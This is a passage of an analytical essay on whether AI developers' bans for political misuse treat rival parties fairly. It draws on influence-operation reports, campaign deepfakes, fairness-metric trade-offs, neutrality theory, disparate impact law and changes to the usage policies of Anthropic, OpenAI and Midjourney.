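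*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises two more operations, whose accounts OpenAI banned in October. Russian operators had created a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Iranian operators had placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found possible links between the Russian campaign and Politology, which Anthropic connected to its case in the Central African Republic. Adding the two companies' totals could therefore count one organisation twice.

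### Why a foreign operation is not a party's conduct

A Chinese or Russian operator who imitates a party's supporters is not one of them, even if a real partisan could have written the same text. The resemblance is often deliberate, and OpenAI notes that foreign operations have long used local issues and sincerely held beliefs to gain credibility. Many Americans, for example, really are worried about their electricity bills. A classifier given only the anti-tariff images of Trump would probably associate them with Democrats.

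Counting foreign-run accounts as a party's supporters can greatly distort a comparison of bans between sides. In an invented example, a developer bans 300 accounts whose output favours side A and 100 whose output favours side B, a ratio of 3 to 1. Investigators then find that a foreign network ran 150 of the accounts favouring side A. Without that network, the ratio is 1.5 to 1. If the developer reported the first ratio, a foreign government could make a party's supporters look dishonest by running accounts that imitate them and get banned.

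Domestic operations are different because the Kenyan and Bangladeshi operators both seem to have been trying to help a side in their own country's politics. It is reasonable to count them among that side's users, but that doesn't make the party responsible. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the Bangladeshi operation.

Separating foreign from domestic users takes work, and the result may be uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe operators who used virtual private networks to disguise their location. The Iranian operators on Claude revealed who they were by naming their institutions and roles in conversation, which a more careful group would avoid. A developer could also abuse the distinction by labelling inconvenient domestic users as foreign. A separate category for accounts of unknown origin would limit that temptation, since investigators would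 not have to assign every account to a party or a foreign state.

### AI-made political media by party

Campaign advertising is the political use of AI that outsiders can see most easily. In the United States, Republican campaigns have used more AI than Democratic ones. *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, April 2026) reported that Republican strategists were using it to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan social media for trends. Democratic operatives had been much slower to adopt it, partly because of worries about privacy and jobs, and their party had rarely used it in adverts.

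The best-known examples come from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm. The AI Incident Database's *Democratic Party* page lists an October 2025 advert in which the committee allegedly used a fabricated video to make Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, appear to endorse a government shutdown. In March 2026 the committee released a video in which James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, seemed to read out his old social media posts. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) noted that Talarico had written the posts but never filmed the video.

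Democrats have used AI in adverts too. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman running for governor of New Jersey, released a largely AI-generated video of himself beating Trump in a boxing ring, according to The Daily Signal. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that the Republicans John Cornyn and Ken Paxton and the Democrat Jasmine Crockett all used AI to some extent in the Texas Senate primaries. Some of the harshest material came from contests within one party. An advert in a Kentucky Republican primary showed fabricated scenes of Representative Thomas Massie dining, checking into a hotel and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen.

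These examples are not enough to calculate a rate of misuse. The Texas Tribune was more systematic than most, reviewing five months of Facebook and YouTube adverts by candidates for high-profile offices in the March primary. But a reviewer can miss AI that leaves no visible trace, and the review covered only one state's primary.

Incident databases cover more cases but record different information. Cybernews, a technology news site, used a database from the company Resemble.ai of more than 2,000 deepfake incidents since March 2024. TechRadar reported that 156 of them involved American political figures. Trump appeared in 90, Marco Rubio in 13 and JD Vance in 12, so three Republicans accounted for 74%. These figures show who appeared in the deepfakes, not who made them. Some of the makers were scammers with no evident political aim, and TechRadar notes that Trump likes to post such images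 of himself. The count therefore can't establish that Republicans were the main victims of attacks, just as the coverage of Senate adverts can't establish that they were the main culprits.

The AI Incident Database sorts cases by who made the system, who used it and who was harmed, which is closer to what a comparison of parties needs. But it depends on people submitting reports, and an advert by a national committee attracts more coverage than one by a county candidate. The summary of campaign deepfakes in OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) is AI-generated and names only the Republican committee, but this does not show that nobody else made any.

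Evidence by party is scarcer for Europe. OpenAI's account of the German Telegram channel concerns a Russian operator, and the channel's hostility to Ukraine and the European Union overlaps with positions at both ends of German politics. *WIRED data*, a table of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024, classifies cases by country and purpose. It separates campaigning, such as an Indonesian consulting firm's use of AI to write speeches, from voting misinformation, such as deepfakes urging Pakistanis to boycott an election. That distinction matters for enforcement, but the table does not count offenders by party.

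### Lawful, labelled and satirical uses

Much of this material was legal, and some of it, such as Gottheimer's boxing match, would not have deceived anyone. The Talarico video was more realistic, but it was labelled "AI-generated" and used sentences he had written. The Kentucky advert showed conduct that never happened. Counting all three as "deepfakes" gives a developer little information about how often each side breaks its rules.

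The law is not consistent either. According to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), 26 states had laws on political deepfakes. Texas has one of the strictest, but according to KION, a local broadcaster, it applies only within 30 days of an election and only to videos made with intent to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The law did not cover the Talarico video's release in March, which was more than 30 days before both the Republican runoff in late May and the general election in November.

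A developer's rule can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bars customers from using its products to make or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, including images and video. Campaigns may still use them for planning, translation and everyday writing. A label would not by itself make a mass-produced attack advert acceptable under this rule. But the adverts described above can't be counted as violations, because the coverage does not establish that the campaigns used OpenAI's models, and a single video may not count as "scaled".

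OpenAI had enforced an earlier version of its campaign rules against a Democratic effort. In January 2024 it banned the account of Delphi, a start-up that had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, the Minnesota congressman then challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. Delphi had made the bot to promote Phillips on behalf of We Deserve Better, a political action committee that supported him. Users saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, but OpenAI still cited its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent. A single ban is not enough to show how OpenAI treated the two parties overall.

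### Why the gap could be larger, smaller or reversed

A side that uses AI more has more opportunities to break the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 Republican campaigns and 20 of every 100 Democratic ones use a model for advertising, and that 5% of the users on each side break a rule. The developer would then sanction three Republican campaigns per 100 and one Democratic campaign per 100, a threefold gap, even though users on both sides broke the rules at the same rate. Republicans' actual lead in adoption may produce few violations, since simulating voters and following trends are ordinary campaign work. Campaign staff are also a tiny fraction of chatbot users, and their habits are weak evidence about everyone else.

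Some rule-breakers will move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do or ban them. Suppose side A has 200 rule-breakers and side B has 100, and 120 of side A's move to open-weight models after a series of bans. Side A now has only 80 on the developer's service, so the developer finds more violators on side B, although nobody's conduct has improved. Changing models is easier than leaving Twitter was, because people who left Twitter lost their followers there, while someone who changes models can keep posting to the same audience.

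Some evidence suggests that operators use more than one model, but none of it shows that one party's supporters do so more than the other's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI about repeat offending on OpenAI's service. Both examples involve professional or persistent offenders, whereas ordinary users who lose an account may just give up.

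AI usage rules also differ from the rules behind the social media findings. Mosleh and colleagues measured links to unreliable news sites, which was relevant to Twitter's policies on misinformation. Anthropic's April 2026 summary of its rules lists deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence political debate, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about how to vote. A person can share many dubious articles without doing any of these things. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging also covers truthful messages, so it will affect whichever side automates more of its campaigning. The same batch of accurate leaflets could break OpenAI's rule and comply with Anthropic's. Broad rules on campaigning can also account for most of the violations counted, as political campaigning did in Anthropic's review of the 2024 election.

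Social media research mostly measured people who shared what others had written, whereas AI developers deal with the people who write it. One operator can supply thousands of sharers. The Bangladeshi operator generated at least 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at Awami League supporters, most of whom may never have used Claude. A side with many credulous sharers and a few prolific writers could have a high suspension rate on a social network but hardly any bans from an AI developer. If a side's supporters each write small amounts of their own propaganda, it could have many AI bans but a low suspension rate.

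## Deciding what equal treatment should mean

Whether a gap in sanctions is unfair depends on what a developer owes each political side, and people who agree on the enforcement data can still disagree about that. Discussions of political neutrality in AI have mostly concerned models' answers. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) called for a workable definition because AI systems seemed certain to become people's main source of political information. Enforcement needs a separate definition, since a developer whose models give balanced answers could still ban one side's supporters unfairly. There are five main definitions to consider.

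- The same rule for all: the developer holds everyone to one written rule, with one process and one standard of evidence. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, describes fair moderation in much the same way and adds a chance to appeal.
- Equal error rates: innocent users on each side run the same risk of a wrongful sanction, and violators on each side have the same chance of getting caught.
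- Equal precision: a sanction is as likely to be correct on one side as on the other.
- Equal sanction rates: the developer sanctions the same share of accounts on each side.
- A shared justification: the developer can defend the rule without assuming that either side's political views are correct.

These can come apart. A developer might, for example, apply one rule to everybody and still have unequal error rates.

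### An example with two sides

Suppose sides A and B each have a million accounts. On side A, 0.4% of accounts break a rule, and on side B 0.1% do. On both sides, the developer catches 80% of violators and wrongly sanctions 0.05% of innocent users.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Violators sanctioned | 3,200 | 800 |
| Innocent users sanctioned | 498 | about 500 |
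| All sanctions | 3,698 | about 1,300 |
| Precision | 86.5% | 61.6% |

An innocent user faces the same risk of sanction on either side, and so does a violator. Supporters of side A will still notice that they lose 2.8 accounts for every one that side B loses. Violations are four times as common on side A, but the gap in sanctions is smaller because false alarms add about 500 sanctions to each side. Supporters of side B may notice that 38% of the sanctions on their side are mistakes, compared with 13% on side A, and conclude that the developer acts against them on weaker evidence. The share of mistakes is higher on side B only because violations are rarer there.

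Suppose the developer wants equal totals and cancels sanctions on side A at random until about 1,300 remain. About 2,075 violators it had caught would keep their accounts, as would the 800 it never detected. A violator would have a 28% chance of a sanction on side A and an 80% chance on side B. Cancelling the mistaken sanctions first would be better, but there are only about 500 of them, so even if the developer found them all, it would still have to let off about 1,900 violators. Raising side B's total to 3,698 would be worse, because side B has only 1,000 violators and at least 2,698 of the sanctions would fall on innocent people.

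Equal precision creates a different problem. To raise side B's precision to side A's 86.5%, the developer would have to reduce the number of innocent side B users it sanctions from about 500 to 125. Catching more of side B's violators would not be enough, because even perfect detection would raise precision there only to 66.7%. If the developer reduced wrongful sanctions for side B alone, an innocent user on side A would be four times as likely to be sanctioned as one on side B, and the outcome gap would grow to 4. A developer that can make this improvement ought to make it on both sides, but that would raise side A's precision to 96% and leave the two unequal.

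| | Same treatment | Equal precision | Equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions (A / B) | 3,698 / 1,300 | 3,698 / 925 | 1,300 / 1,300 |
| Outcome gap | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Detection rate (A / B) | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 28% / 80% |
| False-positive rate (A / B) | 0.05% / 0.05% | 0.05% / 0.012% | 0.018% / 0.05% |
| Precision (A / B) | 86.5% / 61.6% | 86.5% / 86.5% | 86.5% / 61.6% |

### Why no policy can meet every standard

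After a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, researchers proved that the conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings were connected. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With reoffending rates that far apart, a tool whose high-risk labels are equally accurate for both groups must have unequal error rates.

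The proof is a single equation. With v, d and f again standing for the violation, detection and false-positive rates, and q for precision:

f = [v ÷ (1 − v)] × [(1 − q) ÷ q] × d

If q and d are the same on both sides but v differs, f must differ too. In the example, v ÷ (1 − v) is about four times as large on side A, so equal precision put innocent users there at about four times the risk of those on side B. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives two exceptions, which are when the groups have equal base rates and when the system makes no false positives. A developer that never sanctioned an innocent user would have 100% precision on both sides. If it also caught the same share of violators on each side, the outcome gap would equal the fourfold difference in conduct.

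Classifiers often produce a score instead of a yes or no, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions, which for usage policies would be:

- The scores are calibrated on each side, so that among accounts with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70% are violators.
- Violators have the same average score on both sides.
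- Innocent users have the same average score on both sides.

All three can hold only if the sides have equal violation rates or the score predicts perfectly. With calibrated scores, a side's average score equals its violation rate. If violators average x and innocent users average y on both sides, then a side with violation rate v satisfies vx + (1 − v)y = v. Subtracting side B's equation from side A's gives (v_A − v_B)(x − y) = v_A − v_B, so if the violation rates differ, x − y must be 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every violator must score 1 and every innocent user 0.

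Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result applies to human judges as well as software, so a developer could not avoid it by replacing its classifiers with human moderators.

Neither proof shows which standard to give up. For bans, there is a good case for putting equal error rates first, because they describe the risk a person faces given their own conduct. Precision matters more to a reviewer deciding how far to trust a flag. If flags on side B are wrong 38% of the time, the reviewer has a reason to check them more carefully, although that would mean treating the sides differently.

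All these rates depend on reviewers being able to tell a violation from innocent use. If reviewers class one side's satire as deception, banning the satirists counts as correct detection. Error rates and precision could then look equal even though the definition of a violation favoured one side. The reasons for a rule therefore need to be examined separately from the statistics.

### Neutral aims and neutral effects

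Political philosophers have long debated whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and some of their distinctions also apply to a company's rules. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Alan Patten separates a policy's aim and justification from its effects. A developer that restricted automated campaigning to weaken the party that does more of it would lack neutrality of aim. One that did so because it considered that party's ideas worthless would lack neutrality of justification. A restriction with an impartial aim and justification would still lack neutrality of effect if it hurt one party more.

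Patten argues that almost no policy is neutral in its effects. Unpopular ways of life, for example, have a harder time keeping followers under freedom of religion and speech than under a system that forces people to stay. Most liberals don't think the state owes the groups that follow them compensation. A rule against fraud likewise hurts a side more if it has more fraudsters, and few people would call that a defect in the rule.

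A neutral aim is not enough either. Suppose legislators take no view on whether the majority's religion is true, but establish it to increase respect for the state. Their aim is neutral, but the policy favours one religion. Similarly, a developer might enforce its rules more strictly against an opposition party to avoid trouble with the government. Its motive would be commercial, but the opposition's supporters would still have a legitimate complaint.

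Patten's alternative is neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival outlooks equally, even if the results differ. He gives the example of a public field that any group can book for any sport. If hundreds of people want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, the cricketers may never have enough players for a proper game, but both groups have the same right to book the field. An AI developer would do the equivalent by giving users on each side the same standard of evidence, the same care in review and the same access to appeals.

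A rule can apply to everybody and still be unfair. Patten imagines a town that spends general taxes on an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for other pursuits. Anyone may take up lacrosse, so the policy is formally the same for everybody, but it is unfair to people who don't care for the game. A ban on one party's slogan would be unfair in the same way, because hardly anyone outside the party wants to type it.

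In Patten's account, equal treatment carries significant weight, but other considerations can sometimes outweigh it. It also does not extend to outlooks that would deny other people the same opportunity. For example, a movement that wanted to stop its opponents from voting could not demand help with that by appealing to neutrality.

The case for a shared justification depends partly on what outsiders can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that officials' aims are often hidden and mixed, so some philosophers apply neutrality to the reasons officials give in public. Outsiders can't see a developer's motives either, but they can read its explanation of a rule. Supporters of any party can accept the reason "False polling dates stop people from voting," but a party's own supporters can't accept "This party's policies would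 damage the country."

This standard has two weaknesses. First, impartial reasons are easy to find, even for an established religion, so some philosophers would also forbid the state to favour one outlook as a means to a neutral end. Second, someone has to decide whose disagreement counts. The encyclopedia describes several thresholds, from outlooks that survive new evidence and critical reflection down to any product of a person's search for meaning. A low threshold would rule out almost any rule about false claims, because somebody sincerely believes them, while a high one would require the developer to judge which political beliefs are reasonable, the kind of judgement it was trying to avoid.

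There may be no single form of neutrality that suits every decision. *Neutrality as a Twofold Concept* (Zellentin, 2009) compares neutrality of impact, equality of opportunity and justificatory neutrality, and finds that their strengths depend on the context. A developer could reasonably require a shared justification when writing a rule and equal error rates when enforcing it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

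American employment law makes a related distinction. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court explained that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, and also restricts practices that have a disproportionate effect without that intent, or disparate impact. Once a worker shows that a practice has such an effect, the employer can defend it as job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an available alternative that would meet its legitimate needs with less disparate impact.

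These protections cover race, colour, religion, sex and national origin but not party membership, so banning more users on one political side would not by itself give anyone a disparate impact claim. Disparate impact reasoning is useful here only as an analogy. Laws on viewpoint discrimination are a separate subject.

The federal government has also retreated from disparate impact. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from the department's Title VI regulations, which apply to organisations that receive federal money and cover race, colour and national origin. The department reads Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court did in 2001. It also argued that liability for unequal results pushes organisations to treat people differently by race to balance the totals. The Department of Education followed (*US Department of Education Removes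 Disparate Impact Title VI Regulations*, 2026). Changing the Title VI regulations did not repeal Title VII's disparate impact provision, which is part of a statute that Congress passed in 1991.

### Why outcomes might still matter

The choice of which harms to prohibit can favour one side even if enforcement is flawless. Suppose side A's supporters write more fake testimonials from voters, and side B's write more fake reviews of businesses that back their opponents. A developer that prohibits only the testimonials will sanction more people on side A, while one that prohibits only the reviews will do the opposite. Either could truthfully claim to apply one rule to everybody. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers can only approximate neutrality. Looking at outcomes is one way to notice that rules cover one side's habits more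 thoroughly than the other's.

People also have different values when weighing harms against free expression. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* asked 2,564 people whether they would remove posts and punish accounts for denying election results, the Holocaust or climate change, or for opposing vaccination. Other researchers might have chosen topics with a different political balance, and the people who write usage policies face the same choice.

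A lopsided result can also make the side that loses more accounts trust the developer less. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) quotes one moderation practitioner who said that people would undermine even the most effective process if they did not believe its outcomes were fair, and another who said that making moderation more effective often does little for how people perceive it. In a survey of 1,010 American social media users, *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) found that support for ten measures depended partly on how fair each one seemed. But sanctions don't have to be equal to seem fair, since many people would presumably accept unequal totals if they believed that one side broke the rules more often.

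Impartial moderation may even silence people who broke no rule. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, built a mathematical model of a social network with two ideological groups of different sizes. Some members of each group write toxic posts and the rest write civil ones. A reader's utility from a post is:

utility = −α (if the author belongs to the other group) − (1 − α) (if the post is toxic) + a random term

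The number α, between 0 and 1, represents how much readers dislike the other group relative to toxicity. If α is 0.8, a polite post from an opponent lowers the reader's utility by 0.8, while an abusive post from an ally lowers it by only 0.2.

Bao and Liu find that when two groups differ greatly in size and dislike each other strongly, a platform that removes toxic posts regardless of who wrote them leads civil authors in the larger group to write more and those in the smaller group to write less. The removals let the remaining civil posts reach more people. Most of the added readers are friendly to the larger group and hostile to the smaller one, whose civil authors therefore expect more abuse.

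The model applies only partly to AI developers, because a private draft has no audience until somebody posts it elsewhere. It also offers little support for equal sanction rates. The people who fall silent in the model never receive a sanction, so changing the number of bans would not help them, and counting bans would not reveal their absence.

### The case against equalising outcomes

Equal sanction rates would be unfair to individuals, because two people could do the same thing and receive different penalties depending on how often their political allies misbehave. The Department of Justice made essentially this objection about race. Chouldechova thinks that equal selection rates can make sense for jobs and university places but are hard to justify when predicting reoffending. A ban is closer to the second case, because it responds to what someone did and is not a benefit to share between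 groups.

Equal totals would also weaken deterrence on the side with more violations, because each additional violator would lower the others' risk of being sanctioned. Suppose the developer capped side A's sanctions at about 1,300 and the number of violators there then doubled to 8,000. A violator's chance of losing an account would fall from 28% to 15%.

Leniency towards a side's violators can harm other people on that side. For example, the Bangladeshi operator whom Anthropic banned aimed false stories at supporters of the party he was promoting. Leniency also might not restore trust, because side B's supporters could fairly complain that the developer was letting off people it had caught.

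The objections to equal totals do not address the complaint about which harms a developer chooses to police. Rand argues, as MIT Sloan reports, that a neutral policy can still sanction one side more. This is a good defence of how a platform applies a rule against low-quality information, but it assumes that such information is the right target. If the target is wrong, the remedy is to rewrite the rule, because adjusting the number of bans would leave the bad rule in place.

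### A duty to look for a less lopsided rule

A middle view obliges a developer that finds a substantial gap between political sides to investigate the cause and look for a rule or classifier that works equally well with a smaller gap, without promising to eliminate it. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) defends such a duty for housing, employment and credit. The argument rests on model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be equally accurate overall while making mistakes about different people. A company that considers only accuracy will probably settle on one of these models without knowing whether another would have had a smaller gap.

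Black and colleagues want the company to do the searching, because people harmed by its decisions rarely have the data, money or expertise to do it. Their argument is even stronger for AI usage policies, since outsiders can't read the conversations behind a ban.

There is some evidence that searching for a less discriminatory model works. An independent monitor of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, found models that performed comparably with less disparate impact, although the monitor explored only part of the development process. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) retrained a classifier up to 100 times on random resamples of Adult, a standard dataset, and chose the version with the smallest gap between groups. On average, the gap also shrank on new data, with no loss of performance. They also proved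 that finding the best alternative can be computationally intractable, but that a company with full information could efficiently find one close to it.

Testing on new data is essential. If a developer tries many classifiers and reports the smallest gap on the same data it used to choose between them, that gap may be small only by chance.

Suppose that in the earlier example the classifier had treated one of side A's popular slogans as a sign of a coordinated campaign, raising side A's false-positive rate to 0.2%. Side A would have 5,192 sanctions, four times side B's total. That ratio would match the real difference in conduct, and precision would be about 62% on both sides, so the classifier could appear fair. Yet an innocent user on side A would be four times as likely to lose an account as one on side B. Retraining the classifier to ignore the slogan could restore the 0.05% rate, sparing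 about 1,500 innocent people without missing any more violators. Side A would then have 2.8 times as many sanctions as side B, and the developer would have no reason to reduce that ratio further by cancelling correct sanctions.

But equal accuracy is too weak a test of an alternative. Laufer and colleagues note that even a perfectly accurate classifier has a gap equal to the difference in base rates, which here means 4,000 sanctions on one side and 1,000 on the other. To equalize the totals, a developer that knew every violator would have to let off 3,000 guilty people, sanction 3,000 innocent ones, or do some of each. The original policy makes only about 2,000 errors, counting both missed violators and wrongful sanctions, so no policy with equal totals could match its accuracy.

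In principle, a policy could narrow the gap without making more errors, but it may not be desirable. The all-knowing developer could ban every violator on both sides and also ban 2,000 innocent people on side B. It would make no more errors than the original policy, and the outcome gap would fall to 1.3. Nobody should adopt this policy, but an accuracy score would not reveal the problem. A developer should therefore also reject alternatives that shrink the gap by shifting errors from one side to the other.

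Laufer and colleagues found that in realistic settings the gap can usually be narrowed without losing accuracy, because most models are far below the accuracy at which the two goals conflict. Enforcement may be an exception. Violations are so rare in the example that the policy gives the right result for 99.9% of accounts, and Black and colleagues acknowledge that a low error rate leaves less room for improvement. A developer might narrow the gap more by reconsidering a broad rule than by retraining an accurate classifier.

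Investigating a gap in outcomes does not require equalising them, though it does create pressure to balance the totals. Someone who accepts the Department of Justice's argument could object to that pressure, and to sorting people by group to investigate the gap. The law firm Pillsbury's commentary *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* points out that in July 2025 the attorney general had recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of apparently neutral criteria. The firm sees a tension between that advice and the later rule. One way to reconcile them may be to treat unequal results as a possible sign of hidden bias, worth checking even where they create no liability.

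"Equally effective" also needs a definition. According to Black and colleagues, some legal authorities accept alternatives that cost a little more or work slightly less well. In the example, a new rule might spare 400 innocent people and miss 50 more violators. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the violations are. A developer will find it easier to be impartial if, before it knows which side would benefit, it decides how many extra misses it would accept.

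## Writing rules that target conduct rather than opinion

A developer that bans far more people on one political side will have to defend both the rule and the uneven number of bans. Both are easier to defend when the rule concerns something users did, such as inventing many fake voters, than when it concerns what they believe. Since 2023 Anthropic has moved from banning political campaigning towards banning deception, although its current policy still contains some broad wording about false political claims.

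### From a ban on campaigning to a ban on deception

| In force from | Campaigning and lobbying | Personalised targeting of voters | Fake accounts and personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Off limits to businesses | Off limits to businesses | A general rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour |
| June 2024 | Off limits to everyone | Within the ban on campaigning | Rules in several sections |
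| September 2025 | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | Off limits to everyone | Rules in several sections |
| November 2026 | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | No blanket ban | One section for political and commercial deception |

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from political campaigning, advocacy and lobbying. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) extended the ban to all users, who could not use Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position, or to lobby officials about legislation or policy. Read literally, the rule barred a parent from getting help with a letter asking the council to keep a school open. It treated all parties alike, but it restricted honest persuasion along with fraud.

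Anthropic relaxed the ban in September 2025. According to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, the company would now prohibit only political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the targeting clause, which ruled out "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The clause did not distinguish between a campaign that sent frightening falsehoods to anxious voters and one that used a voter list to send Spanish leaflets to Spanish speakers.

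The version in force since 12 November 2026 drops that clause and brings together the rules on deception. Anthropic explains in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but users had to piece the rules together from the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic also says it has refined its political restrictions in every version to allow appropriate use.

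The new section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits inventing personas, media outlets or organisations to mislead others about who is speaking, how many people agree, or whether they are dealing with a human. It also prohibits hidden sponsorship, supposedly independent outlets that share one source, and selling any of this as a service. The same rule applies to a shop that invents customers and a campaign that invents supporters. The French agency that rewrote stories for opposing audiences would break it regardless of which side paid.

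A separate section on elections prohibits bulk automated messages that hide their artificial origin, content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or election authority, interference with voting, and deception or intimidation that keeps people from the polls. Campaigns may now personalise their messages, but building voter profiles by monitoring people's online activity without consent would probably still break the policy's surveillance rule.

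The elections section also prohibits "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", including claims about candidates, parties and policies. A reviewer applying this clause has to decide whether an exaggerated attack on a tax plan is misleading. The clause is also broader than Anthropic's summary of the previous version in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which mentioned misleading information only in connection with voting processes.

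Anthropic describes most of the 2026 changes as clarifications. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, Cornelißen (2026) points out that customers and lawyers can now hold a company to terms that used to be implicit. But one change gives Anthropic more discretion. Rijo observes that the earlier policy allowed sanctions if the company learned of a violation, while the new one allows them if it suspects one. Precise wording protects users less when the developer can act before establishing that they broke the rule.

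Anthropic announced the policy on 8 October, but it took effect nine days after the midterm elections of 3 November. That timing avoided one possible complaint, since neither party gained a new campaign tool just before the vote.

### OpenAI and Midjourney

OpenAI also began with a broad ban. Futurism's *This is what it took?* reported that OpenAI's policies prohibited any use for political campaigning or lobbying. The Mozilla Foundation quotes the company's early explanation that it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Despite the ban, Mozilla got ChatGPT to write personalised campaign adverts in about five minutes.

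When many people break a rule without consequence, the developer can choose whom to punish. Every banned user may then have broken the rule, even if violators on one political side are much more likely to lose their accounts.

OpenAI later narrowed its rule to large-scale use. *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a user's post on the company's forum, quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, as telling *The New York Times* that campaigns could use the tools and that OpenAI was trying to prevent "scaled use". Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a campaign may get help with research, internal memos, slogans and a speech that a person will deliver. It may not mass-produce campaign messages, automate outreach, run a public chatbot or use the model to decide which voters receive which message. The ban includes messages tailored to different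 groups, even if a person checks each one first. OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", so a volunteer who asked for one leaflet for students and another for pensioners might break the rule. OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give society and governments time to adapt to AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore disagree about campaign bots that don't deceive voters. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) describes bots trained to sound like a candidate, which hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants. Anthropic's election rules would probably allow such a bot if the candidate had authorised it and voters knew they were texting a machine, but OpenAI's would not. Banning a bot may not remove it. According to the Social Science Research Council, OpenAI suspended chatbots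 for Dean Phillips and for Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign, but Kennedy's returned with a different model provider.

Midjourney, an image generator, has a simpler and apparently broader rule. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Midjourney tells users not to make images for political campaigns or to try to sway an election. Under that wording, even a single honest campaign poster would break the rule.

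### Testing a draft rule

A rule should name an act that the developer can observe, and the developer can check this before anyone loses an account over the rule. For example, the developer can see in a conversation that a user asked for forty comments under forty invented names. It has to infer that the user is trying to influence an election, and the spreading of a rumour usually happens on another service. Agents change this somewhat, because a model that operates a browser may post the comments itself. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic holds whoever builds or runs an agent responsible for what the agent does through such tools.

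The drafters should also swap the parties in a set of borderline examples and check whether they still accept the results. If they would ban the claim that one party's budget will bankrupt the hospitals, they should be willing to ban the same claim about the other party's budget. The swapped claims need similar evidence behind them, since the facts may differ between parties. People from both sides should answer separately before comparing answers, because drafters who know the purpose of the exercise can easily persuade themselves that they are being consistent. A bad rule can still pass this test. For example, swapping the parties would not have revealed anything wrong with Anthropic's 2024 ban on advocacy, because it prohibited everyone's leaflets.

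Stating the harm helps show how much a rule needs to cover. If the harm is that voters turn up on the wrong day, the rule can cover only voting instructions. OpenAI's aim of buying time gives much less guidance, because almost any campaign use could fall under it and no particular event would end the restriction. A developer with that aim could at least set a date for reviewing the rule.

A rule about falsehoods is easier to defend if it covers claims that people can check against a record, such as the date of an election, and leaves contested claims to public argument. Some claims can't be checked until later. *Bluesky will remove false voting information before the November 3 midterms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the social network Bluesky labels premature claims of victory and removes them if official results disprove them. An AI developer can't attach a label to text that a user has copied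 elsewhere, so it has to decide immediately whether the model should write the claim.

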